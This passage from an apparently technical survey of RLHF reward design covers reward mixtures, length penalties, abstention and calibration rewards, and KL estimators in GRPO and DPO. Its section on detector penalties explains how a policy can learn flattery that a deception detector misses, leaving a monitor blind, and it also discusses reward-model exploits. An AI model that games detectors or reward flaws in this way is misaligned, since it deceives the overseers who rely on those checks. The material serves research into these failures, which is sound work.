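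*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses three reward levels for responses to open-ended safety prompts: −1.0 for unsafe, +1.25 for basic safe, and +2.50 for safe and friendly. With these values, a policy can earn more reward by risking unsafe responses. A policy whose responses are safe and friendly 70% of the time and unsafe 30% of the time averages 1.45, while one that always gives basic safe responses averages 1.25. Changing the unsafe reward to −5 would lower the first policy's average to 0.25, so the always-safe policy would score higher.

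Companies publish much less about released models. Wang and Xiong note that rule-based approaches to preference learning remain largely proprietary, with few public rule sets. Even *Llama 2* gives only part of what is needed: it reports its switching rule, threshold and β values, but a reader would still need the two reward models and the prompt tags to calculate the score of a new response. Publishing only the weights used to combine the scores wouldn't be enough either, because their effect, like that of β, depends on the scale of the scores.

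### Testing a mixture before a full run

Developers can test a mixture on responses sampled from the reference policy, as they do when checking a single reward model. They score each response on every term separately, then compare the scores within each prompt.

A term's spread multiplied by its weight shows how much influence it has on the combined score. If helpfulness has a standard deviation of 1.5 and safety 0.5, then under equal weights, differences in helpfulness are typically three times as large as differences in safety. A small spread can also mean that violations are rare, so developers should look at the worst scores as well as the standard deviation. The training algorithm may also change the balance. For example, *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately within a group, which can give a low-variance safety signal more influence, as *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*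 (2026) points out.

Correlations between terms matter just as much. When the KL penalty is strong and the policy moves only a little, the target formula implies that the average of term 1 in a two-term mixture changes by approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(w_1 \operatorname{Var}(s_1) + w_2 \operatorname{Cov}(s_1, s_2)\Big)$$

Let $s_1$ be safety and $s_2$ helpfulness, with the standard deviations above, a correlation of −0.4 and weights of 1. The bracket equals 0.25 − 0.30, or −0.05, so training would make the policy slightly less safe even though the objective rewards safety. The safety weight would have to exceed 1.2 for the average safety score to rise. Adding a new reward can similarly weaken the effect of an existing one. OpenAI suspected this had happened in the sycophantic GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

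Developers can also remove one term at a time and see which of the sampled responses then scores highest. If removing the safety term never changes the top response, the term has no effect on those prompts. If removing it makes the top responses more helpful and no less safe according to independent evaluators, the term is probably penalising something other than harm. This requires no training, because the samples and scores already exist.

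Wang and colleagues used a similar best-of-N test, with up to 191 samples per prompt, to separate the effect of the combined reward from optimisation problems. Equal weighting was the best plain sum in that test, and 60% on helpfulness was best in RLHF, so the test came close to the right weight. But choosing the best of 191 samples moves the policy at most about 4.3 nats from the reference policy, and some of their RLHF runs reached about 14. Short training runs, each with one term removed, can test responses that the reference policy rarely or never produces.

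## Adding penalties for length, errors and detected misconduct

Developers often add a term to the reward to stop one fault, such as padding, confident wrong answers or flattery. The term changes the score of whatever its formula measures, which may cover only part of the fault and may also include some good responses.

### How much of the early improvement was length

Models usually write longer responses after RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the gain in reward came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to questions, judged by people), RLCD (conversations with machine-generated preferences) and Stack (technical questions, with answers ranked by upvotes). They grouped responses from before and after training into 20-token length bands and compared the rewards within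 each band. Any gain within a band must come almost entirely from something other than length.

| Dataset | Average tokens, before → after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |

For the last column, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length and peaks at a chosen target $L_0$:

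$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{L(y)}{L_0} - 1\right|$$

where $L(y)$ is the number of tokens in the response. Policies trained on this formula beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on human or synthetic preferences.

Language models judged these comparisons and may favour long answers, but that bias can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer responses than the length-only policy (141 tokens against 118), but won only 48% of the time. Removing the KL penalty from length-only training also gave longer responses and a lower win rate. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty made the policy add description rather than repeat itself, because repetition would have moved it further from the reference policy.

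The researchers traced most of the problem to the reward models. The WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, and it picked the preferred response 61.5% of the time. When the researchers balanced the training data so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The model had learned little from the comparisons except that people chose longer answers. These results come from small models and noisy datasets from 2023, so the percentages are out of date, but any team can repeat the banded comparison on its own policy.

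### Taking length out of the score

The simplest remedy charges a fixed price per token:

$$r'(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \alpha L(y)$$

In the target distribution, each extra token then multiplies a response's probability by $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$, whether the token is padding or part of a necessary step in an explanation.

Subtracting a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the score $r_\phi$ changes its covariance with length $L$ to $\operatorname{Cov}(r_\phi, L) - \alpha\operatorname{Var}(L)$. The correlation between score and length is therefore zero when $\alpha = \operatorname{Cov}(r_\phi, L)/\operatorname{Var}(L)$. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens and the correlation before the penalty is 0.5, this penalty is half a point per 100 tokens. The covariance and variance both change as the policy changes, so a penalty that is right at the start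 of training may be wrong later. The penalty also removes reward that long answers deserved, if some of them scored well because they were more complete.

Length penalties have had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues scaled theirs by the reward's recent standard deviation, and on two of their three datasets the reward did not rise during training. In the AutoRule experiments, Wang and Xiong added a length penalty to GRPO with an ordinary reward model. The length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 15.1% to 16.2%, but the uncorrected rate fell from 16.1% to 12.5%, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 7.68 to 7.29 out of 10.

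Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, remove length from the reward model instead. Their reward model has two outputs, or heads, which share all the layers below: a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. Training minimises three losses together:

1. The usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the sum $r^Q + r^L$, so that the two heads jointly explain people's choices.
2. A length loss, $|\rho(r^Q, L)| - \rho(r^L, L)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch. It pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's correlation towards one.
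3. A loss that keeps the two heads' weight vectors at right angles, so that they read different features of the response.

The length head accounts for the part of people's choices that length predicts, so the quality head doesn't have to. The developers then discard the length head and train the policy on $r^Q$ alone.

On held-out comparisons, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Overall accuracy had hidden a large bias toward longer responses. The ordinary reward model scored the preferred response higher in 86.8% of comparisons where people preferred the longer response, but in only 39.3% where they preferred the shorter one. For the two-headed model, these figures were 82.4% and 45.4%, so it was still wrong more than half the time when people preferred the shorter response, even though its scores had almost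 no correlation with length.

The experiments used Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model. Because a judge might prefer long answers, the researchers compared policies with similar average lengths. At responses of 210 tokens or more, policies trained with *ODIN* scored higher than those trained on an ordinary reward model, even though the researchers tried more settings for the ordinary runs. Eight students who compared responses of matched length also favoured *ODIN*. A linear penalty per token helped less, and the researchers say this is because it can remove only a linear relationship between length and reward. *ODIN* needs a feature that a program can measure, so it would be harder to apply to flattery than to length.

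### Length penalties in reasoning models

Models that reason in writing before they answer can produce thousands of tokens per problem, and here developers penalise length mainly to save computation. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, write most such rewards in one form:

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{acc}}(x,y) + w(x,y)\,R_{\text{len}}(x,y)$$

The weight $w$ can depend on whether the answer is correct or how hard the question is, and this choice can determine whether the policy attempts hard problems. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and the length penalty subtracts 0.06 per thousand tokens. A 10,000-token attempt solves a problem 60% of the time, and a 1,000-token attempt solves it 10% of the time. If the penalty applies to every response, the long attempt averages 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the short one 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.04, so training favours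 the short attempt. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, the long attempt averages 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24 and the short one 0.1 × (1 − 0.06) = 0.094, so training favours the long attempt.

GRPO can also give length more influence than its weight suggests. When every sampled answer to an easy question is correct, their scores differ only because of length. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns these differences, however small, into advantages as large as those produced by differences in correctness. Multiplying or dividing the length weight by ten does not change the advantages in such a group.

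Zhao and colleagues use a cruder rule. A response earns 1 if it is correct and no longer than a limit $\tau$, and 0 otherwise, so shortening a response that is already within the limit earns nothing extra. They also drop the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation. Training then amounts to sampling responses, keeping those that are both correct and short enough, and fine-tuning the model to imitate them. They call this on-policy SFT and compared it with several published methods on five mathematics benchmarks, starting from small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model.

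| Method | Accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters | Tokens | Accuracy, 7 billion parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.0% | 10,178 | 73.3% | 8,199 |
| ThinkPrune | 56.8% | 2,806 | 69.7% | 4,188 |
| O1-Pruner | 57.2% | 4,787 | 72.8% | 7,162 |
| L1 | 57.8% | 2,268 | 67.3% | 2,356 |
| LASER | 59.8% | 4,909 | 72.8% | 3,660 |
| On-policy SFT | 59.9% | 2,186 | 72.8% | 2,454 |

Much of the original reasoning was evidently unnecessary, since LASER and on-policy SFT both cut it by more than half on each model and lost at most half a point of accuracy. The other methods either lost more accuracy or saved less reasoning. But an average over easy and hard problems can hide where accuracy falls. With L1, the larger model's accuracy dropped by less than a point on GSM8K's school problems, but from 54.0% to 39.3% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult competition. On-policy SFT lost little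 on either, though the evidence for its advantage comes from its own developers' tests. Under its rule, the policy also learns nothing from a problem if no correct solution fits within $\tau$ tokens, because every response scores zero.

### The price of readable reasoning

A reward for correct answers leaves the form of the reasoning free. DeepSeek found that its R1 models mixed languages within one chain of reasoning, which made it hard to read. According to the company's 2025 report on R1, the developers added a language-consistency reward equal to the fraction of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language:

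$$r_{\text{lang}}(y) = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

The developers reported a slight loss of performance and accepted it because people preferred the readable version.

Such a loss is unsurprising given the size of the term. If a correct answer earns 1 and developers add the fraction at full weight, a chain that is half in another language earns 0.5 less. Mixing languages would have to raise the chance of a correct answer by 50 percentage points to offset that. Training therefore strongly discourages mixing, even on problems where it helps a little.

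A format reward involves the same kind of tradeoff, with less at stake. Wang and Xiong describe R1's format reward as encouraging the model to put its reasoning between designated tags, which lets a program separate the reasoning from the answer. Once the policy has learned the format, every response earns the reward, so the reward no longer affects how responses compare.

### When a wrong answer should cost more than no answer

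Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary scoring encourages it. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so any answer that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns about 1/365 of a point on average.

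Hallucination starts in pretraining, where some facts appear too rarely for a model to learn them reliably. Kalai and colleagues argue that testing models in ways that reward guessing helps hallucination persist through later stages of training. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model that never guesses will rank below an otherwise identical model that always does. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a peer-reviewed version of their argument, appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

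The argument is mainly about evaluation, but it also applies to training because the usual reward in RLVR has the same form. However, a guess that succeeds once in 365 attempts will rarely succeed in a group of eight or sixteen samples, and the policy learns nothing from a group in which every response scores 0. Training therefore mostly reinforces guesses with a moderate chance of success and does little to discourage those that almost never succeed.

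The obvious correction is to charge for errors. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. If the policy's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With an error penalty of λ = 0, the policy should always guess. With λ = 1, it should answer when it is more likely right than wrong, and with λ = 3, only when its confidence is above 75%. Developers who want a confidence threshold of $t$ can set λ to $t/(1-t)$. Kalai and colleagues give the same formula, but their printed example pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2 instead of 3.

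They suggest writing the penalty into each question's instructions, so that a single model could adjust its caution to the stakes. But existing models did this badly in *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025), which tested 11 of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the penalty for an error stated. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time, and raising the stated penalty from 1 to 100 barely changed either figure.

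Mohamadi and colleagues therefore put the penalty into training. On the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, they trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model for each value of λ. The share of correct answers for λ = 10 and the abstentions for λ = 1 can be calculated from their other figures.

| λ in training | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
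| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | 91% | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and reduced correct answers by one point. Raising it to 10 removed another 3.5 points of errors but also about 25 points of correct answers, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than seven times as much harm as a correct answer does good. If the λ = 10 model was otherwise as able as the λ = 0 model, it would have correctly answered about three quarters of the questions it declined. Declining them was consistent with its reward, which favors declining any question the model has less than a 91% chance of getting right.

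The same researchers trained a smaller model on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. Penalties of λ = 1, 2 and 5 cut wrong answers from about 15% to under 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. At λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. At λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

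The size of the penalty probably explains this. At λ = 20, an answer must be right more than 95% of the time to be worth giving, and a model early in training is rarely that reliable on any puzzle. Training therefore favours abstaining on all of them. Once all the responses in a group abstain, they all score 0, and without a difference in scores, training doesn't move the policy back towards answering. Starting with a low penalty and raising it as accuracy improves might prevent this, though these experiments didn't test that.

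Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model with λ written in the prompt, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues had in mind. It became only slightly more cautious as the stated penalty rose, and it did worse than the separate models. An alternative is to keep several models and pass a question to a less cautious one when a model abstains. Starting with the λ = 10 model and moving down to λ = 0 gave 90.0% accuracy on MATH with an average of 1.58 queries per question.

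### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this by having the policy write a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after its answer. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

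$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big]$$

The expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The policy therefore does best by stating its confidence honestly and, since $p^2$ rises with $p$, by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.2.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, the policy could earn the maximum by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score, another standard way to grade forecasts, can also favor deliberately wrong answers, even when combined with the reward for correctness. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct, given with 60% confidence, would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.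 The Brier term avoids this because it can subtract at most 1.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several paragraphs, and separately on mathematics. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. The middle columns show the HotpotQA model's results on six other datasets.

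| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Other datasets, accuracy | Calibration error | Maths accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

Training on correctness alone reduced calibration error on the training task but increased it on unfamiliar questions, where accuracy hardly changed. Adding the Brier term improved calibration on both, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the benefit came from the reward, as telling the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty lowered calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

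The remaining error of 0.21 on other datasets is large. If it all came from overconfidence, answers with a stated confidence of 75% would be right about 54% of the time. A separate classifier trained to predict whether the correctness-only model was right also came fairly close, with errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, though it requires running a second large model.

If a model states its confidence, each user can choose their own threshold after training, whereas the abstention reward fixes one in advance. In Mohamadi and colleagues' comparison on MATH, whenever errors were penalized, models trained for the specific penalty did better than a confidence-stating model with a threshold applied afterwards, especially when the penalty was high. Developers who know how heavily to penalize errors can train with that penalty directly, while those serving many kinds of user have more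 reason to train the model to state its confidence. Both rewards need a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Penalising what a detector catches

Flattery and deception can't be checked against an answer key, so penalising them requires a detector, which can be a classifier, a judge model or a probe that reads the model's internal activations. The penalised score is $r(x,y) - c\,d(x,y)$, where $d$ is 1 if the detector flags the response and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the size of the penalty. Cases that the detector misses keep their full reward, as do responses whose errors an evaluator overlooks.

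We return to the earlier example with poor, good and flattering responses at β = 1, leaving out the rare exploit. We assume the detector flags about three quarters of the flattery that the reference policy produces. The target formula gives the best policy with and without a penalty of 2 on flagged responses.

| Response | Reference policy | Reward before penalty | Best policy, no penalty | Best policy, penalty of 2 |
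|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 40.0% | 0 | 10.9% | 14.8% |
| Good | 40.0% | 1.5 | 48.9% | 66.3% |
| Flattery, flagged | 15.0% | 2 | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| Flattery, missed | 4.9% | 2 | 9.9% | 13.4% |

The penalty reduces total flattery from 40% to 19% and makes good responses more common, but undetected flattery rises from 10% to 13%. Its score doesn't change, so it gains part of the probability that detected flattery loses, in proportion to its earlier probability.

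A developer who watches only the detector would see flagged responses fall by 82%, although flattery has fallen by just 53%. The detector is unchanged, but its catch rate drops from 75% to 29% because the policy now produces mostly the kind of flattery it doesn't detect.

Raising the penalty $c$ soon stops helping, because flattery can't fall below 14%, the share that missed flattery would have if all flagged flattery were gone. A detector that caught 95% of the reference policy's flattery would reduce the total to 11% with the original penalty of 2. Lowering β to 0.2, with the first detector and the same penalty, raises missed flattery to 60% of responses, because it still outscores the good response by half a point.

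A false alarm can also put a good response below a poor one, since a penalty of 2 lowers its score from 1.5 to −0.5. If the detector tends to flag warm but accurate praise, training will teach the policy to withhold praise that users have earned. A stricter threshold for flagging reduces these mistakes but leaves more flattery unpenalized.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) examined when using a lie detector to help label training comparisons makes a model honest and when it teaches the model to evade the detector. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught more than 90% of deceptive responses, when a strong KL penalty kept the policy close to an honest reference policy, and when training used DPO on a fixed set of responses rather than GRPO, which explores new ones. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and had already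 been trained to be honest, so the 90% figure may not hold for more capable models. Penalising a model's written reasoning also risks evasion, because training can change what the model writes without changing what it does.

Cundy and Gleave also recommend monitoring with a detector that is not used for labelling. In the flattery example, a second detector with different blind spots, or a regular human review of unflagged responses, would show that flattery remained at 19% when the first detector reported 5.5%.

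## Checking that the training algorithm follows the written objective

The target distributions in the earlier sections assume that training maximises the composite objective exactly. In practice, the training code may compute the KL penalty's gradient wrongly, rescale the rewards, or learn so slowly on some prompts that the policy never gets near its target. The average reward can rise normally in each of these cases, so developers have to check for these problems separately.

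### Estimating the KL penalty

Training estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens. Let $u_t$ be the reference policy's probability of the sampled token divided by the trained policy's probability of it. The two most common estimators are

$$\text{K1}_t = -\log u_t, \qquad \text{K3}_t = u_t - 1 - \log u_t$$

K1 is the log-ratio that InstructGPT used. Both estimators have the correct average, but K3 is never negative and usually varies less. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B 50% each, and the trained policy gives A 60% and B 40%. Both estimators average 0.020 over samples from the trained policy, but K1 is 0.18 for A and −0.22 for B, while K3 is 0.016 for A and 0.027 for B.

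Developers also choose where to put the estimate. They can subtract it from the reward as a fixed number, as InstructGPT did, or add it to the loss and differentiate through it, as GRPO does. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare the four combinations. For an estimator $\widehat{\text{KL}}$, the full gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\text{KL}}\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \widehat{\text{KL}}\big]}_{\text{from the loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\text{KL}}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{from the reward}}$$

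Putting the KL estimate in the loss supplies only the part of the gradient that comes from how the estimate changes for a given response. Putting it in the reward supplies only the part that comes from how the chance of sampling that response changes. With K1, the first part averages zero, so putting K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient.

K3 equals K1 plus $u_t - 1$, a term that averages zero under any policy. The full gradient of that average is also zero, because the part from the loss cancels the part from the reward. Using K3 only in the loss or only in the reward leaves out one of these parts, so an unbiased estimate of the penalty gives a biased gradient.

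The middle column shows how strongly we calculate each version of the penalty pushes the log-odds of A back towards the reference policy, for β = 1 and the policy that gives A 90% when the reference policy gives it 50%. The last column shows what happened when Shah and colleagues trained language models on the models' own samples.

| Estimator and placement | Push towards the reference policy | Training of language models |
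|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.198 | |
| K1 in the reward | 0.198 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.202 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.400 | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss has the same effect as using no penalty, apart from added noise. Putting K3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference. K3 is 2.39 for B and 0.14 for A, so it penalises B more, even though the policy already gives B too rarely.

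With K3 in the loss, the gradient at each token is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ instead of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The two gradients are almost equal near the reference policy (0.100 and 0.097 when A has 60% probability), but when A has 99%, the K3 gradient is 0.49 and the other is 0.045. The runs may have stayed stable because K3 so strongly opposes moving nearly all probability away from a response.

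The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, with a rule checking the answers. With β = 0.05, using K1 in the reward instead of K3 in the loss gave Qwen average relative gains of 6% on two mathematics tests and 19% on three science tests. The corresponding gains for Llama were 16% in mathematics and 4% in science. Using K3 in both the reward and the loss, which also gives the correct gradient, beat using it in the loss alone.

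Better scores don't prove that training followed the objective more closely, though. Raising β lowered performance in these experiments, and in a separate test on code reasoning, training with no penalty did best. K1 in the reward might therefore have done better partly because it constrained the policy less. Shah and colleagues measured entropy and divergence during training and say that neither explains the difference. Their small test on short binary sequences is better evidence of whether training follows the objective, because they could calculate the true gradient exactly. Only K1 in the reward had a consistently low bias over 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each.

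### What group normalisation does to rewards

GRPO also divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. Two rollouts with scores of 0 and 1 get advantages of −1 and +1, and so do two rollouts with scores of 0 and 2. In a group of two, the advantages therefore show only which rollout scored higher. In larger groups, they also preserve the relative spacing of the scores, but not their overall scale.

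Normalising a score after summing its parts can hide how many criteria a rollout met. Suppose a rollout earns one point for a correct answer and one for the right format. When paired with a rollout that fails both criteria, it gets the same advantage whether it meets one or both. *GDPO* normalises each reward separately before adding them, which would give the pair advantages of ±2 if the better rollout meets both criteria and ±1 if it meets only one.

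However, separate normalisation also changes how much a one-point difference in each reward counts relative to the other. In the earlier bathroom-cleaning example, response X beat Y by 1.8 points on helpfulness and lost by 1.6 on safety, so X won under equal weights. If X and Y form a group of two, separate normalisation gives X +1 for helpfulness and −1 for safety. Its total advantage is zero, so training no longer favours either response. Developers have to choose the weights again because they now apply to the normalised scores.

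Even with a single reward of 0 or 1, normalisation changes what GRPO maximises. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, show that for large groups, GRPO's expected gradient on a prompt is

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big[2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big]$$

where $p$ is the policy's success rate on that prompt. The written objective gives the same value to a gain of one percentage point on any prompt. GRPO gives it about five times as much weight at a success rate of 1% or 99% as at 50%. This affects the outcome when prompts compete for the same parameters. Extra weight on hard problems may be what developers want, but it isn't in the formula they wrote down.

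### Where to put the penalty in GRPO

Normalisation also undermines the advice to put K1 in the reward. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct and their log-ratios are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Once the penalty is subtracted, their rewards differ only by multiples of β. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels β, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether β is 1 or 0.001. On such a prompt, training pushes the policy at full strength to reduce its divergence, even when β is small.

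Yao and colleagues tried K1 in the reward with ordinary GRPO on three Qwen models, and training collapsed every time. Shah and colleagues avoided the problem because their main experiments used RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other samples without dividing by the standard deviation. So K1 belongs in the reward only if the algorithm doesn't rescale the total reward afterwards.

For GRPO, Yao and colleagues calculate the advantage from the original reward and subtract the penalty afterwards:

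$$\hat A_t = \hat A^{\text{GRPO}} - \beta \sum_{j \ge t} \text{K1}_j$$

The sum of penalties starts at the current token because changing that token can't affect the penalties on earlier ones. It includes later tokens because an early choice can lead the response into text where the policy has moved far from the reference. A penalty in the loss misses this effect because it covers only the current token.

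The table shows the share of problems that each model solved at least once in 16 attempts, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. Readers can calculate these averages from the published results.

| Model size | Before training | GRPO, no penalty | GRPO, penalty in the loss | GRPO, penalty after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 36% | 49% | 51% | 52% |
| 4 billion | 47% | 59% | 68% | 67% |
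| 30 billion | 56% | 65% | 62% | 73% |

The corrected penalty helped the largest model a great deal but made little difference to the other two. The theoretical case for it is good, but we can't yet assume that it improves performance in general.

Large training runs often generate rollouts with a slightly older copy of the policy to save time. In that case, none of the four combinations of estimator and placement gives the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues tested this with a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Training stayed stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but became unstable with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward, or no penalty. A KL penalty can therefore help keep training stable even when its gradient is only approximate.

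### The policy at which GRPO settles

If GRPO's gradient differs from that of the written objective, it will generally settle at a different policy. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out which one. They treat each response as a single choice and ignore clipping. For the usual version, with K3 in the loss, the policy stops changing when every response that it still gives satisfies

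$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{1 - A(y)/\beta}$$

where $A(y)$ is the response's average advantage under that same policy. The target distribution instead multiplies the reference probability by an exponential of the score.

The formula follows from balancing the advantage, which raises a response's probability, against K3 in the loss, which lowers it with a strength of $\beta(1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$. That strength never exceeds $\beta$, however rare the response was under the reference policy. The correct penalty grows with the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so it keeps getting stronger as the policy makes a rare response more common.

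This is a serious weakness if the reward model badly overrates a rare response. The table uses the formula to calculate the final probability of the response in the earlier example, which exploits a flaw in the scoring and has a reference probability of 0.1%.

| β | Target distribution | K3 in the loss, no division by standard deviation | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
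| 2 | 0.7% | 48% | 0.2% | 17% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 74% | 3.2% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 87% | 50% | 79% |

At β = 1, the written objective keeps the exploit's probability below 4%, but GRPO with large groups settles at 48%. Groups of two do much better because the size of the reward model's mistake has no effect, so a win by the exploit counts the same as any other win. These results are worst cases, since real implementations apply the penalty at each token, and a response that is unlikely at several tokens is penalized several times. Training may also take a long time to sample the exploit.

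Ignoring the size of score differences also causes problems. Suppose there are only two answers, and the better one scores 0.01 higher and has a reference probability of 0.1%. At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in a popular training library, the target distribution gives the better answer a probability of only 0.13%. GRPO settles at 96% with groups of two and 99.8% with very large groups, and it would settle at the same values if the score difference were 10.

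Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the penalty as training proceeds, because the scores vary less once the policy concentrates on one response.

To recover a policy of the usual RLHF form, Vojnovic and Yun stop dividing by the standard deviation and multiply K3 by the ratio of the sample's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. This ratio equals 1 when the two policies are the same, but its gradient restores the missing part of the K3 gradient. This is equivalent to putting K3 in both the reward and the loss.

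### Prompts where the policy learns slowly

An algorithm with the correct gradient can still take too long to reach its target. If a policy has a separate adjustable logit for each response, the derivative of average reward with respect to response $i$'s logit is $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$, where $p_i$ is the response's probability, $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ is the average reward. The length of the gradient can't exceed the standard deviation of the rewards over the policy's responses.

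*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* therefore points out that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still be a poor teacher. If its scores for the policy's responses have a standard deviation of 0.01, learning could be a hundred times slower than with a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying all rewards and β by 100 would fix this if the spread were that narrow on every prompt, but not if it were narrow on only some of them.

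The gradient is also small when the policy rarely finds a correct answer. At a success rate of 0.1%, it is about 250 times smaller than at 50%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps by reducing this gap to a factor of about 16. But only 1.6% of groups of 16 samples would include a correct answer, and the other groups would provide no signal. Normalisation also amplifies tiny score differences that are just noise in the reward model.

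### Falling probabilities in DPO

DPO needs no rollouts and no estimate of the KL gradient, but its policy can miss the target in another way. Its loss depends only on how much the preferred response gains in log-probability relative to the rejected one, so both responses can become less likely while the loss falls.

Suppose the preferred and rejected responses each start at 20% probability, and training lowers them to 10% and 1%. At β = 0.1, the loss for this comparison falls from 0.69 to 0.58, even though the policy is now half as likely to give the response people preferred. The 29 percentage points that the two responses lost have gone to responses outside this comparison, some of which may be worse than both.

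Researchers call this likelihood displacement. It can occur when the two responses are so similar that lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. With enough comparisons across all responses, the loss would also determine where the lost probability should go, so the exact optimum isn't the problem. Developers should track the probability of preferred responses, not just the gap between preferred and rejected ones.

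### How the path of training changes the result

Several policies can have the same objective value, for example when there are several correct answers and no KL penalty. The training path then determines which one the developer gets.

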